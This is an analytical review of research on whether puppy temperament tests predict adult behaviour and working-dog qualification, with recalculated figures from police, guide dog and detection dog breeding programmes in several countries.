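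In a study of five captive wolf cubs, the differences between cubs tested alone did not stabilize until they were 86 days old, and some of the most fearful cubs became the friendliest. The Institute of Canine Biology presents this reversal as a finding about Riemer's border collies. It asks whether breeders are rejecting puppies that would have had the best temperaments as adults, but a study of five wolves is weak evidence that they are.

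Adolescence could change behaviour again. The brain reorganises during puberty, and Riemer and colleagues cite research suggesting that social experience at that age has lasting effects. Sweden's armed forces choose their dogs at 15 to 18 months. Fratkin and colleagues found that young dogs were about as consistent when retested as adults as when retested while still young, with average correlations of 0.40 and 0.38. If adolescence undid earlier differences between dogs, those retested as adults should have been less consistent. The averages come from different studies with different tests, so they can't rule out an effect of adolescence, but they show no sign of a large one.

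Homes affect dogs too. In one survey, pet dogs that had little exposure to towns between three and six months of age were more likely to be aggressive or avoidant. Owners also train and play with their dogs in different ways. Bergevi adds that breeders receive the puppy-test results, so a new owner may work on the weaknesses the test found, and successful training would make the test look wrong.

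In the meta-analysis, working dogs were no more consistent than other dogs, with an average correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.41. If differences between homes were the main problem, working dogs should have been more consistent than pets, because their programmes raise them in more uniform conditions. Wilsson and Sundgren's dogs also came from a working-dog programme, and their puppy scores predicted almost nothing.

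Part of the weak match probably comes from using different tests. Nobody can give a seven-week-old puppy the same test as a grown dog, and a puppy's interest in a soft toy may not be the same thing as an adult's willingness to bring its owner a ball. Fratkin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.49 when researchers used the same test both times and 0.27 when they used different ones. In Vienna, the trait that carried over was exploration, which the researchers measured in nearly the same way at both ages. But they also measured greeting in similar ways, and it didn't carry over at all, so the different tests probably don't explain the whole gap.

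Finally, a single short test is a noisy sample of behaviour, because a puppy may be sleepy or have just eaten. In the Vienna study, people who scored the same videos mostly agreed well, so careless scoring was not the problem, but this doesn't show that the puppy would have behaved the same way the next day.

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation either. Milius's *Puppy tests flunk long-term checkups* describes a Canadian study of 46 litters in which puppy-test results agreed moderately well with information from the breeders but lacked the long-term predictive power that owners hope for. *Personality traits in companion dogs* found that adult pets' scores on a battery of staged tests stayed very consistent over several years.

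Fratkin and colleagues' figures for short gaps are consistent with this. When less than ten weeks passed between tests, the average correlation was 0.60 for adults but only 0.25 for young dogs. Either young dogs change quickly, or their behaviour varies more from day to day. Testing the same puppies on several days in one week would help show which. If the scores varied widely within the week, a school could improve its forecasts by averaging several tests. If they held steady that week but drifted over the following months, more testing at eight weeks would not help much, and the school would have to wait until the dogs were older.

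Riemer and colleagues suggest that a puppy test might predict whether a dog qualifies even if it can't predict any single trait, because qualifying depends on many behaviours and errors in measuring each of them may partly cancel out. They cite studies of guide and police dogs in which puppy scores seemed to predict success. But Fratkin and colleagues found that combined scores were no more consistent over time than single ones, and Wilsson and Sundgren's puppy test predicted neither later behaviour nor success in service work.

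## Police dogs in South Africa and the Czech Republic

Two police breeding programmes have reported far better results than the Swedish and Austrian researchers did. Both tested German shepherds at seven or eight weeks, much as the large Swedish study had, and both concluded that puppy scores help predict which dogs will qualify. The South African evidence is stronger, and its published tables are detailed enough to recalculate the results.

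### Eight tests and a 103-day course

Up to 70% of the dogs bred at the South African Police Service Dog Breeding Centre proved unsuitable for police work, and many became watchdogs for security companies. Slabbert and Odendaal wanted to identify these dogs early, so they followed 167 puppies from 49 litters, born between January 1994 and March 1996, and gave each one eight tests.

The first two tests took place at eight weeks. In the obstacle test, a handler called the puppy from the far end of a fenced course, and the puppy had to get through a tunnel and over steps and an A-shaped ramp to reach him. In the retrieval test, the handler threw the puppy's favourite toy onto open ground. The puppy could earn two points for each of five things, including paying attention to the task, finding the toy and carrying it straight back.

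The puppies repeated the retrieval test at 12 weeks. At 12 and 16 weeks they also took a startle test, in which a stranger jumped out from behind a bush or wall. A puppy scored 0 if it ran away and stayed away, 5 if it ran but came back, and 10 if it barked or attacked. In a gunshot test, also at 12 weeks, someone out of sight fired three blanks about 20 metres away. A puppy passed if it listened and then went back to playing.

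The last two tests, at six and nine months, measured aggression. A stranger struck at the dog with an old rag. The dog scored 0 for hiding behind the handler, 5 for standing firm without attacking, and 10 for biting the rag and holding on.

Four police dog handlers, each with at least ten years' experience, did all the scoring, and the researchers averaged their scores. No handler scored his own dog. Slabbert and Odendaal report that the four never differed by more than two points, and take this as a sign of high inter-rater reliability. But they give no statistic for agreement, and two points is about the typical spread between puppies on the first retrieval test, so the handlers could have disagreed a good deal about an individual puppy.

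To qualify, a dog had to pass a 103-day patrol course with an average mark of 80%. Dogs had to chase a pretend criminal over at least 50 metres and hold him while he fired blanks. They also had to search buildings and bush for hidden people, follow an hour-old track for 400 metres, and find small objects in long grass and bring them back. Each dog's outcome was known at 18 to 24 months. Of the 167 dogs, 71 (43%) qualified. Slabbert and Odendaal don't say how many of the other 96 dropped out for health reasons.

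### What the scores predicted

Slabbert and Odendaal classed scores of 0 to 4 as low, 5 to 6 as average and 7 to 10 as high, and counted the successful and unsuccessful dogs in each band. We can use these counts to work out what would have happened if the centre had used a cut-off of 5.

| Test | Scored 5 or more | Of these, qualified | Scored below 5 | Of these, failed | Share of failures caught |
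|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 8 weeks | 90 | 47 (52%) | 77 | 53 (69%) | 55% |
| Retrieval, 8 weeks | 65 | 48 (74%) | 102 | 79 (77%) | 82% |
| Retrieval, 12 weeks | 82 | 52 (63%) | 85 | 66 (78%) | 69% |
| Startle, 12 weeks | 117 | 57 (49%) | 50 | 36 (72%) | 38% |
| Startle, 16 weeks | 123 | 59 (48%) | 44 | 32 (73%) | 33% |
| Aggression, 6 months | 70 | 49 (70%) | 97 | 75 (77%) | 78% |
| Aggression, 9 months | 77 | 60 (78%) | 90 | 79 (88%) | 82% |

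Of the 167 dogs, 71 (43%) qualified and 96 (57%) failed. Dogs that passed the startle tests were barely more likely to qualify than dogs picked at random. Retrieval at eight weeks was a much better predictor, since 74% of the puppies that passed it later qualified (its positive predictive value) and 77% of those that failed it did not (its negative predictive value). It classified 127 dogs (76%) correctly, compared with the 96 (57%) that would have been classified correctly by predicting that every dog would fail.

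The correlation between passing the cut-off and qualifying is about 0.51, which is very unlikely to be due to chance with 167 dogs. By comparison, Scott and Bielfelt's puppy scores in California had an average correlation of 0.14 with later behaviour.

If the centre had selected puppies by the retrieval test, it would still have dropped 102 of them at eight weeks, including 23 of the 71 that became police dogs. To fill 100 training places with puppies that passed, it would have had to breed about 257, and 74 of the 100 would have qualified instead of 43. That would be worthwhile if training a dog costs far more than breeding one. In a period when only 30% of dogs were suitable, about 62% of the puppies that passed would have been suitable.

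Aggression at nine months predicted success better still. Of the 43 dogs with high scores, 39 (91%) became police dogs. Slabbert and Odendaal understate this as 54.9%, which in their tables is the share of successful dogs that had high scores (39 of 71). They make the same mistake with the low scorers, reporting that 82.2% failed when the tables give 79 of 90 (88%).

### Three tests combined

The best-known result from this study combines retrieval at eight weeks with aggression at six and nine months. Slabbert and Odendaal write that these three tests together correctly predicted 81.7% of the unsuccessful dogs and 91.7% of the successful ones. The two percentages are probably swapped, since 58 of the 71 successful dogs is 81.7% and 88 of the 96 unsuccessful dogs is 91.7%, while no whole number of dogs in either group gives the percentage reported for it.

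On that reading, the combination correctly classified 146 of the 167 dogs (87%). The nine-month aggression test alone, with a cut-off of 5, correctly classified 139, so adding the other two tests raised the total by only seven.

The combined figure is therefore weak evidence about testing eight-week-old puppies, because it depends mostly on a test of nine-month-old dogs, which the centre had already raised and trained for most of a year. Slabbert and Odendaal acknowledge that the nine-month test doesn't allow a much earlier decision, because the centre previously decided at 12 to 18 months.

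They also report no check on held-out data. They picked the three most useful of eight tests and measured their accuracy on the same dogs, so the figures are probably too high. In *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs*, Riemer and colleagues write that researchers usually decide which parts of a puppy test are predictive after seeing the results, and that the chosen parts often differ between studies.

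This objection applies less to the single-test figures in the table. Their cut-off of 5 is the middle of the scale and the researchers' own boundary between low and average, so nobody adjusted it to fit the outcomes. But retrieval at eight weeks stands out partly because it was the best of several early tests, so its true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

Knowledge of the scores could also have influenced the outcomes. To prevent this, the researchers kept the score sheets until the police had decided on each dog. But the evaluators were police handlers who had watched every test, and the researchers don't say whether these handlers helped choose dogs for the course.

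### Practice between the tests

The puppies practised most of the tested skills between tests. Handlers threw sticks and balls for them at least twice a week. Someone fired blanks while the puppies played, first from 40 metres away and eventually from 10. At 10 to 12 weeks, the puppies watched a man provoke their mothers into barking and threatening him through a fence.

The dogs began their own sessions at six months. They stood in two rows with their handlers while a man ran between them, whistling and shouting. After some weeks, he let them bite a rag. The centre expected every dog to bite a padded arm guard by nine months.

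The nine-month test therefore partly measured how the dogs had responded to three months of police training. Between six and nine months, the number of dogs with high aggression scores rose from 26 to 39 among those that eventually qualified and fell from seven to four among those that failed. A dog's response to early training helps predict how it will respond to more training, but a breeder could not get this information from an untrained puppy.

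A change in how the centre raised its dogs may have strengthened the link further. Until the start of 1995, puppies went at 16 weeks to a unit that also handled dogs up to two years old, where the youngest got the least attention. The centre then opened a separate unit for dogs between 16 weeks and nine months, hoping to raise its success rate. If the new unit improved both the aggression scores and the chances of qualifying, they would be correlated even if the scores did not predict success among dogs raised in the same way. Slabbert and Odendaal do not compare the dogs raised before and after the change.

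None of this could have affected the first retrieval scores, which is one reason to take them seriously. Practice may also explain why retrieval predicted slightly worse at 12 weeks than at eight, although most studies find that later tests predict better. Of the 96 dogs that later failed, 79 scored low at eight weeks and 66 at 12 weeks. Pfaffenberger had warned that people can easily teach a puppy to retrieve, but that a puppy taught this way won't be a willing worker. If he was right, four weeks of practice made some unwilling puppies look more promising than they were.

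### Does it help if the test resembles the job?

Slabbert and Odendaal designed their tests around situations that a police dog would meet at work. They were sceptical of popular tests in which someone lifts a puppy off the ground, rolls it onto its back or pinches its ear. These tests rely on the assumption that a puppy that struggles will resist control as an adult, which critics cited by the researchers regard as unproven. The restraint tests on border collies in Vienna didn't support this assumption either.

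The two most useful South African tests closely matched parts of the patrol course, which requires a dog to bite a man and hold on, and to fetch a thrown object. They also matched the two most common reasons that dogs failed, which were lack of aggression, followed by inability to retrieve. Lazarowski and colleagues also found evidence for work-like tests in detection dogs, where such a test predicted selection from three months of age.

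But the gunshot test was just as realistic, and it wasn't a statistically significant predictor of success. Only nine of the 167 puppies failed it. The puppies had been hearing gunshots since they were six weeks old, and nearly all of them had got used to the noise. Eight of the nine never became police dogs, so the test may well identify a few puppies that won't succeed, but those eight were only 8% of all the puppies that didn't become police dogs. The startle test was also one of the weakest predictors, even though a police dog searching in bush may well meet someone who jumps out at it.

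A puppy test's resemblance to part of the job probably helps most when many dogs fail at that part and the puppies still differ in it. Retrieving met both conditions at the South African centre. Slabbert and Odendaal say their centre had never selected its breeding dogs for retrieving, and they suspect this was an important cause of its high failure rate. Retrieving might not meet both conditions at a kennel that had bred keen retrievers for generations.

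### The Czech test

The Czech police also had a problem with dogs that didn't meet the standard. Pavel Vápeník, who worked at the police kennel in Prackovice nad Labem, devised a puppy test from his own experience and began using it in 1985. *Selekční kritéria pro štěňata NO s ohledem na dosažení kategorie* (Churavá, 2010), a Czech thesis on choosing German shepherd puppies for police work, describes the test's ten tasks.

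Before feeding, the tester takes a seven-week-old puppy away from its littermates and leads it along a set route past distractions such as barking dogs. The puppy climbs over a 20-centimetre board and up five concrete steps. The tester bangs a shovel on a metal manhole cover right next to the puppy, then leads it into an unfamiliar room and leaves it there alone while someone thumps on the window. The tester comes back, watches how the puppy greets people and moves around, and bangs a weight on a metal tabletop. Finally, the tester rolls a tennis ball, which the puppy has never seen before, and drags a rag along the floor for it to chase and bite.

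The tester scores each task from 0 to 5, and a score below 3 is unsatisfactory. Under the rules, the same person should do all the testing. This keeps the scoring consistent, but it doesn't show whether a second tester would give the same scores.

Svobodová, Vápeník and colleagues (2008), in *Testing German shepherd puppies to assess their chances of certification*, compared the scores of 206 puppies with whether they later passed police certification. The pass rate was much higher than in South Africa, at 72% (148 dogs). The researchers found that the ten tasks fell into three groups: movement (including obstacles and behaviour towards people), response to noise, and what they called attitude to predation, which covered the ball and the rag. They used these groups and the puppy's weight to estimate its chance of certification.

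Heavier puppies were more likely to pass, as were puppies that chased and fetched the ball and followed the rag. Puppies that reacted less to noise also did better. Brady and colleagues report the opposite in their review, but Svobodová and colleagues state that a higher noise score meant a weaker reaction and that puppies with weaker reactions were more likely to pass.

All four links were statistically significant, but they were weaker than the South African result for retrieval. Dividing each test statistic by the number of puppies and taking the square root gives a rough correlation. This is about 0.24 for weight, 0.24 for the ball and rag, and 0.16 for each of the other two. Weight was therefore about as informative as the best part of the behavioural test. In the correlations that Churavá reproduces, weight was almost unrelated to any of the ten scores, so heavier puppies weren't simply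 bolder or more playful. Weight may have reflected sex, litter size or health.

The movement result is harder to interpret. Puppies that scored lower for moving about, crossing obstacles and interacting with the tester were more likely to pass. The scoring system marks these puppies down, so adding up all ten scores would have made the total less useful. In South Africa, by contrast, puppies with better scores on the obstacle course were more likely to succeed.

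Part of the explanation may be statistical. Puppies that moved confidently around the room also tended to like the ball (correlation 0.33), so the movement result may apply only after adjusting for interest in the ball. The South African startle test at 12 weeks seems to show a similar effect. Successful dogs had scored higher on it, but the summary table gives it an odds ratio of 0.69, which means higher scores went with lower odds of qualifying. The type of work may also matter, since *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* links high activity to success in drug-detection dogs.

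Churavá also describes tests of 164 puppies at the other Czech police kennel, in Domažlice, between 2004 and 2006. Again, heavier puppies and those more interested in the ball were more likely to pass. Some of these puppies may have been among the 206, so the result may not be independent confirmation.

### Radios and shooting ranges

Later Czech work suggests that the noise score depends partly on where a puppy grows up. In *Increased resistance to sudden noise by audio stimulation during early ontogeny*, Chaloupková, Svobodová and colleagues (2018) played a national radio station to 19 puppies for 20 minutes, three times a day, from 16 to 32 days of age. At seven weeks, these puppies scored better on the shovel task than 18 other puppies from the same three mothers, which had not heard the radio. In *Behavioural selection criteria for Czech police puppies*, puppies with mothers from the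 Domažlice police kennel, which is near a shooting range, scored better on noise than puppies with mothers from the police kennel at Prackovice.

The radio might have made the puppies permanently steadier, or it might only have prepared them for the test. The experiment ended at seven weeks, so it can't show which. Either way, a noise score means something different at a quiet kennel than at one next to a shooting range, so a cut-off that works at one might not work at the other.

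A task also can't predict which puppies will qualify if they all get the same score on it. In *Cortisol and Secretory Immunoglobulin A Response to Stress in German Shepherd Dogs*, a later study of Czech police dogs, researchers gave a group of puppies the same ten tasks but left out the results because the puppies didn't differ on eight of them.

### The reply to the sceptics

Svobodová and colleagues concluded that puppy tests designed for police dogs are a reliable tool, "contrary to skeptical assumptions", and that differences in method probably help to explain why studies disagree.

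The studies may disagree partly because many of the discouraging ones measured whether single traits lasted into adulthood, while the police studies measured whether dogs qualified.

The argument works less well against Wilsson and Sundgren, who also studied service work in the same breed and had more dogs than the two police studies combined. Riemer and colleagues likewise observe that, across the whole literature, the studies with the most dogs have given less promising results. An explanation based on differences in method would need to specify which difference matters, and the two successful studies don't agree on that, since they found opposite results on obstacles.

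The South African and Czech results do agree about chasing and fetching, and Riemer and colleagues note that this kind of playfulness is also among the predictors in guide dog research. That makes retrieving the best-supported item in these puppy tests. Other police kennels could check Slabbert and Odendaal's cut-off by testing a new group of puppies at eight weeks and training all of them. If the cut-off holds, puppies scoring 5 or more on retrieval should qualify far more often than the rest.

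## One puppy test at two guide dog schools, in Britain and the United States

A puppy test that works at one guide dog school may not work at another. Guide Dogs UK found that some scores on its puppy test were related to whether a dog qualified. An American school gave the same test to its own puppies and found that none of the scores were related to qualifying.

### Eight situations and eleven scores

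Guide Dogs UK calls its test the Puppy Profiling Assessment. As Evans, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Crossbreed genetic analysis of a standardised behavioural test* (2015), most mothers give birth in volunteers' homes, and the puppies move to the school's breeding centre at six weeks of age. During their week there, they have veterinary checks, vaccinations, an intensive socialisation programme and the test. They then go to their puppy raisers.

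*Genetic evaluation of guide dogs in the UK* (Evans, 2015) describes the eight situations. An assessor the puppy has never met calls it to follow, tries to get it to retrieve a toy, restrains it, exposes it to a noise and strokes it. The puppy also encounters a tunnel, a ramp and a moving piece of soft bedding called the squirrel. The assessor scores its first reaction to each situation from 1 to 7. For the toy, the stroking and the squirrel, the assessor adds a second score for how the puppy then responds to the assessor, making 11 scores in all.

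The best score on this test is in the middle of the scale, whereas on the Behavior Checklist it is usually at the top. A 1 means the puppy showed very little confidence or responsiveness, a 7 means it showed too much, and the school expects puppies that score 4 to be the most likely to qualify. This makes averages misleading, because a puppy that scored 1 on the ramp and 7 on the squirrel would have the same average as one that scored 4 on both.

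Lucy Asher and her colleagues gave the test to 587 puppies and published the results in 2013. According to Evans, five of the 11 scores were associated with later success: both stroking scores, the ramp score, and the scores for the puppy's response to the assessor after the toy and after the squirrel. The puppy's first reaction to the toy was not among the five, although chasing and fetching were the best predictors in police dogs. How a future guide dog treated the person once the toy was out seems to have mattered more. Pfaffenberger had valued fetching for a similar reason.

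The school revised the test in light of these results and has used it routinely since April 2012.

### What the cut-off achieved

Of the puppies in the trial, 465 trained as guide dogs, and 64% of those qualified. Asher and her colleagues proposed a cut-off, and Riemer and colleagues report in *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* how the dogs on each side of it fared. Some counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

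| | Qualified | Did not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | about 297 | about 153 | 450 |
| Below the cut-off | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | about 298 | about 167 | 465 |

Of the 15 puppies that scored below the cut-off, 14 (93%) failed to qualify, whereas 15 puppies picked at random would have included five or six failures. Puppies above the cut-off were only slightly more likely to qualify than the whole group (66% compared with 64%). The cut-off identified only 14 of about 167 failures, or 8%.

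Some of the 167 probably failed for health reasons. Evans reviewed the 7,892 dogs that the school withdrew between 1995 and 2012 and found that 68% left because of behaviour and 29% because of health. If the trial dogs failed for the same mix of reasons, about 114 of them failed on behaviour, and the cut-off would have identified at most 12% of those.

The reasons for withdrawal may help explain why the test missed so many of the dogs that were later withdrawn. High distraction accounted for 22% of the behavioural withdrawals and low confidence for only 9%. The test mainly measures confidence and responsiveness to people, and a six-week-old puppy in a room with an assessor faces few of the distractions it will later meet in the street. The test's closest measure of distraction is probably the score for responding to the assessor after the squirrel.

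The 93% failure rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 low-scoring puppies. The true rate for such puppies could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%. If the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which dogs had failed, the true rate is probably lower than 93%.

Even so, this cut-off would be worth using if it holds up. Guide Dogs UK would have had to breed about two more puppies to end up with the same 298 guide dogs, but it would have trained about 13 fewer dogs.

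The cut-off removed 3% of the dogs in the trial, and the school later aimed to remove the same share of its puppies, or about 42 of the roughly 1,400 it breeds each year. According to *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*, the school withdrew 352 dogs for behaviour in 2013 after they had gone to puppy raisers, 72% of them during formal training. The puppy test therefore does not prevent most of the school's late failures, which are expensive.

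A cut-off this lenient would barely change the overall success rate. The same paper follows 1,401 dogs born between December 2011 and the start of 2013, most of them late enough to have taken the test once it was in routine use. Of the 1,311 that didn't die, move to other organisations or become breeding stock, 816 (62%) qualified. That is slightly below the 64% in the trial, but the two groups aren't closely comparable, and the cut-off could have added at most about two percentage points.

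### The price of a stricter cut-off

The school could catch more failures by raising the cut-off, but it would also reject more good dogs. The first row of the next table uses the trial's results. The other two rows are invented, using the assumption that the failure rate falls as scores rise, as expected if the scores are informative at all.

| Puppies removed | Failures among them | Future guide dogs among them | Share of failures caught | Success rate of the rest |
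|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (trial) | 14 | 1 | 8% | 66% |
| 60 (invented) | 38 | 22 | 23% | 68% |
| 150 (invented) | 78 | 72 | 47% | 72% |

The strictest cut-off excludes almost half the puppies that would fail, but it also excludes nearly one future guide dog for each of them. To finish with 298 guide dogs, the school would have to breed 148 more puppies than without a test, but would train only 50 fewer. At Guide Dogs UK's average of about seven puppies per litter, that means 21 extra litters.

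The real figures could be worse than the invented ones. If the scores did not predict success among puppies above the trial's cut-off, 66 of every 100 extra puppies the school removed would have become guide dogs. The trial supports removing a few puppies with extreme scores, but it gives much less support for ranking the other 97%.

### 249 puppies in California

Guide Dogs for the Blind, the Californian school where Pfaffenberger had developed his puppy test, studied whether the British test would work there. It analysed data from 249 puppies and found that none of the eight subtests indicated whether a puppy would become a guide dog or a breeding dog. The school published the full results as *Evaluating the generalizability of a standardized behavior test in predicting programmatic success* (2024) and summarises them in *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?*

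These puppies were in effect an independent test of the British findings, so the result counts against those findings more than another weak correlation from the original school would have. However, the summary doesn't give the share of the 249 that succeeded or the strength of any link, so "no subtest predicted success" can mean either that the links were close to zero or that they were too weak to detect.

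The result also doesn't directly contradict the British cut-off. A combined score might still pick out a few very unsuitable puppies, even if no single subtest is much use across the whole group. If the American puppies had scored like the British ones, only about eight would have fallen below the cut-off. If seven of those eight had failed, it would have been hard to attribute to chance at a school with the British school's success rate.

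### Chance and sample size

Part of the British result could have been luck. When researchers compare 11 unrelated scores with an outcome, chance alone will usually make at most one look significant, far fewer than the five found here. But the 11 scores came from the same few minutes of each puppy's life, so if one was misleading, others may have been misleading in the same way. Luck probably doesn't explain all five links, but it probably exaggerated them, as it may have done for the South African retrieval test.

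The American study was also smaller, with 249 dogs compared with 465 in the British study. A correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant with 249 dogs, and about 0.09 with 465. If each of the five British scores had a true correlation of 0.10 with success, the American study would have had about a one in three chance of detecting any particular one. It would have missed all five about 12% of the time if the scores were independent, and more often if they overlapped. The small sample is therefore a possible explanation, though missing all five for that reason alone would be somewhat unlikely.

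It also does little to defend the test. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in outcomes. If the links are too weak to detect in 249 puppies, they are too weak to help anyone choose between two ordinary puppies.

### Differences between the schools

The test may also work in Britain but have changed in some way when it was used in California. Scores depend on the assessor's judgement, and only three people, working alone or in pairs, did the British testing that Evans analysed. They might have given a 4 to behaviour that an American assessor would score differently. Hunt (2025), in *Genetic influences on puppy and juvenile guide dog behaviour*, used six other published tasks on 399 guide dog puppies and found differences between assessors even within Britain.

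Small differences in age at testing could also shift the scores. In Evans's data, puppies' interest in the toy rose by about 0.04 points with each day of age. A school that tested ten days later might see scores about 0.4 points higher, and a cut-off copied from Britain would then be too low. But a uniform shift wouldn't by itself stop the scores from predicting success, because the puppies would still rank in the same order.

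The mix of Labradors and golden retrievers also seems an unlikely reason for the test to fail. Guide Dogs UK mostly uses these two breeds and crosses between them, and Evans estimated that a pure Labrador scores about two-thirds of a point higher than a pure golden retriever when restrained. No other score differed detectably with the proportion of Labrador, and the restraint score wasn't one of the five linked to success. The schools' dogs could still differ in inherited traits that vary within a breed.

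Rearing is a more plausible reason because it can change which puppies look unusual. According to the International Working Dog Registry's *GD Bart Puppy Test* (2023), a presentation about a 21-part test for eight-week-old puppies, the amount of early socialisation affects how reliable a puppy test is. Guide Dogs UK has developed a socialisation programme for the first six weeks of life, which makes adult dogs more confident and less anxious, according to the charity's *canine science* page. Timidity may be a lasting problem in a puppy from a well-socialised litter but only a lack of practice in one that has met few people.

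The home where a puppy is raised after the test also matters. British researchers reported in *Social rearing environment influences dog behavioral development* that dogs raised in homes with children were more excitable and distractible, while those with more experienced puppy raisers were less distractible. If homes vary more at one school than at the other, puppy scores will predict less at that school.

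Finally, the two schools may have released dogs for different reasons. Evans describes Guide Dogs UK's success rate, about 70% of the dogs it breeds, as high by international standards. The Californian analysis counted breeding dogs as successes, and schools choose those partly for their health and ancestry. If it also counted dogs released for health reasons as failures, any link between temperament and success would have looked weaker. Guide Dogs for the Blind says training methods and environment may explain differences between programmes, but it doesn't test either in its summary.

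The two schools could narrow this down by having the British assessors score videos of the American puppies. If their scores predicted success in California, the problem would be the scoring. If they still didn't, the schools could look at rearing, training and release decisions, or conclude that the original links were never strong enough to matter. That last explanation needs the fewest assumptions, since the British school had learned so little about most of its puppies from the test.

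### Homes and breeding

Guide Dogs UK also uses its test to match puppies with homes, according to *Factors influencing training success in guide dogs* (Blythe, 2020). For instance, a puppy that ignores the assessor might go to an experienced raiser. If this helped low-scoring puppies succeed, the test would seem less predictive. The same could have happened with the Swedish puppies whose breeders received the results.

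The scores may also help the school choose which dogs to breed. In the thesis, Evans analysed 2,127 puppies from 298 litters and found that nine of the 11 scores were partly heritable. Tootill, Evans and colleagues (2015) reported eight in the published version, *Genetic evaluation of traits in a standardized behavioral test*. All five scores linked to success were heritable in the thesis, with heritability estimates of 0.21 to 0.22 for the two stroking scores and the response to the assessor after the toy, 0.12 for the ramp and 0.09 for the response after the squirrel.

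Genetic differences accounted for only about 1% of the variation in puppies' reactions to noise (a heritability of 0.01), while the session in which a puppy took the test accounted for 11%.

With a heritability of about 0.2, breeding can change scores slowly. If a school's puppies averaged 3 for their response to the assessor, and it bred only from dogs that had averaged 4, the next generation should average about 3.2. The school would have to stop selecting for higher scores once its puppies reached the middle of the scale, or it would start to produce overconfident dogs. Evans and colleagues also found six pairs of scores with conflicting genetic effects, so improving one score in a pair could make the other worse.

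Most of the puppy scores were more heritable than any of the scores the school later gave the same breeds and their crosses, for which the highest estimate was 0.15. This doesn't necessarily mean that puppy temperament is more genetic than adult temperament, because many different people gave the later scores. In some of the early assessments, differences between scorers accounted for more than half of the variation. Having three assessors score every puppy produces more consistent data, which makes genetic differences easier to see.

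Evans writes that a score is worth breeding for only if it predicts success and is heritable. The Californian result casts doubt on whether puppy scores predict success, and so does the same school's earlier experience of breeding from high scorers on Pfaffenberger's test. Breeding for less fear may work better than breeding for a high overall score. Hunt found that anxious and fearful behaviour was consistently heritable in British guide dogs, and that reactions to novel objects and surprising events were the most heritable of the puppy measures.

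A breeding programme can also use scores from much later in a dog's life instead of puppy scores. In the Labrador programme described in *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits*, a trainer rates how trainable each dog is when it finishes training or the school rejects it. One trainer gave all the ratings from 1983 to 2007, and a second has given them since. The ratings describe the dog at an age that matters for guide work, although a trainer who has just seen a dog rejected may well rate it lower for that reason.

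## Detection dogs bred in the United States

Two American programmes that bred dogs to find explosives tested them several times during their first year, starting at about three months. A kennel that tests only once can't tell a slow starter from a dog that will never suit the work. Repeated tests might help if changes in a dog's scores also help predict its success.

### Airport security dogs in Texas

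The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, bred its own detection dogs in Texas from 2002 to 2012. Its first dogs came from the Australian customs service. *Genome scanning of behavioral selection in a canine olfactory detection breeding cohort* (Eyre, Zapata and colleagues, 2022) traces the customs dogs to the guide dog association whose records Goddard and Beilharz analysed. In its early years, the customs programme took dogs unsuited to guiding.

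Most of the TSA's dogs were Labradors. Volunteers raised them from eight weeks and brought them back at three, six, nine and 12 months for two short tests. In the search test, a tester threw a scented towel for the dog to fetch, threw it into tall grass, and then hid it under one of ten flowerpots. In the environment test, the dog walked through a busy place: a general store at three months, a woodworking shop at six, an airport cargo area at nine and a passenger terminal at 12. Trainers from a separate section then decided which dogs to accept for detection training.

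McGarrity, Sinn and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the predictive validity of behavioral codings and behavioral ratings*, tried two ways of scoring these tests. Staff rated qualities such as confidence from 1 to 5 straight after each test. Other people, mostly students, watched the videos and counted or timed specific behaviours, such as how often a dog froze. The trainers accepted 43 of the 52 dogs in the sample (83%).

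The two methods did equally well. Depending on the test and the method, the formulas classified 44 to 46 of the 52 dogs correctly (84.6% to 88.5%). But predicting that the trainers would accept every dog would have been right for 43, only one to three fewer. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same dogs they had used to build the formulas, and one formula used six predictors to explain just nine rejections.

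Only about 30% of all the dogs the programme bred or bought were eventually certified for real work, which is a separate step from being accepted for training.

### Improvement over the first year

McGarrity and colleagues compared each dog's improvement over its first year with its average score for the whole year. Lazarowski and colleagues cite the study as showing that improvement predicted selection and that a score at a single age did not, which misstates the comparison. The next table converts McGarrity and colleagues' results for the staff ratings into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5 means that one extra unit on the researchers' scale multiplied a dog's odds of acceptance by five. Averages and improvement use different scales, so their odds ratios aren't directly comparable.

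| Staff rating | Odds ratio | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental stability, average | 5.3 | 1.2 to 22 |
| Environmental stability, improvement | 5.5 | 1.3 to 23 |
| Hunt drive, average | 1.8 | 0.7 to 4.7 |
| Hunt drive, improvement | 4.6 | 1.4 to 15 |

Environmental stability combines the ratings for confidence, concentration, initiative and responsiveness on the walk, and both its average and its improvement predicted acceptance. Hunt drive combines the ratings for searching and for holding on to the toy. Only its improvement was statistically significant, but its average may also have mattered, because the range includes a more than fourfold increase in the odds of acceptance. All four ranges are wide because the trainers rejected so few dogs.

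Among the video measures, a dog's grip in a tug-of-war predicted acceptance, but its willingness to carry the toy around by itself did not. In a 2020 review, Lazarowski and colleagues suggest that tugging may also reflect a wish to interact with a person. Guide Dogs UK similarly found that its puppies' response to the assessor after the toy mattered more than their first reaction to the toy.

The type of camera also predicted success. The odds of success for dogs filmed with a head-mounted camera were less than a twentieth of those for dogs filmed with a hand-held one. Camera type probably stood in for another factor, such as when the dogs took the tests. If so, the trainers' standards may have shifted over time, as seems to have happened at the Australian guide dog school.

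Improvement is of little use for an early decision, because the last test took place at 12 months, when the trainers were about to decide anyway. Eyre, Zapata and colleagues (2023) examined single ages in *Machine learning prediction and classification of behavioral selection*, using records of 628 Labradors from the same programme. They built prediction rules on 70% of the dogs and checked them on the other 30%. The next table gives the results on that 30% for logistic regression, one of their three methods. "Failures" are dogs that the programme dropped for behaviour.

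| Age | Search test: share of failures caught | Search test: predicted failures that failed | Environment test: share of failures caught | Environment test: predicted failures that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% | 58% | 5% | 33% |
| 6 months | 24% | 73% | 24% | 46% |
| 9 months | 22% | 58% | 24% | 50% |
| 12 months | 32% | 88% | 26% | 56% |

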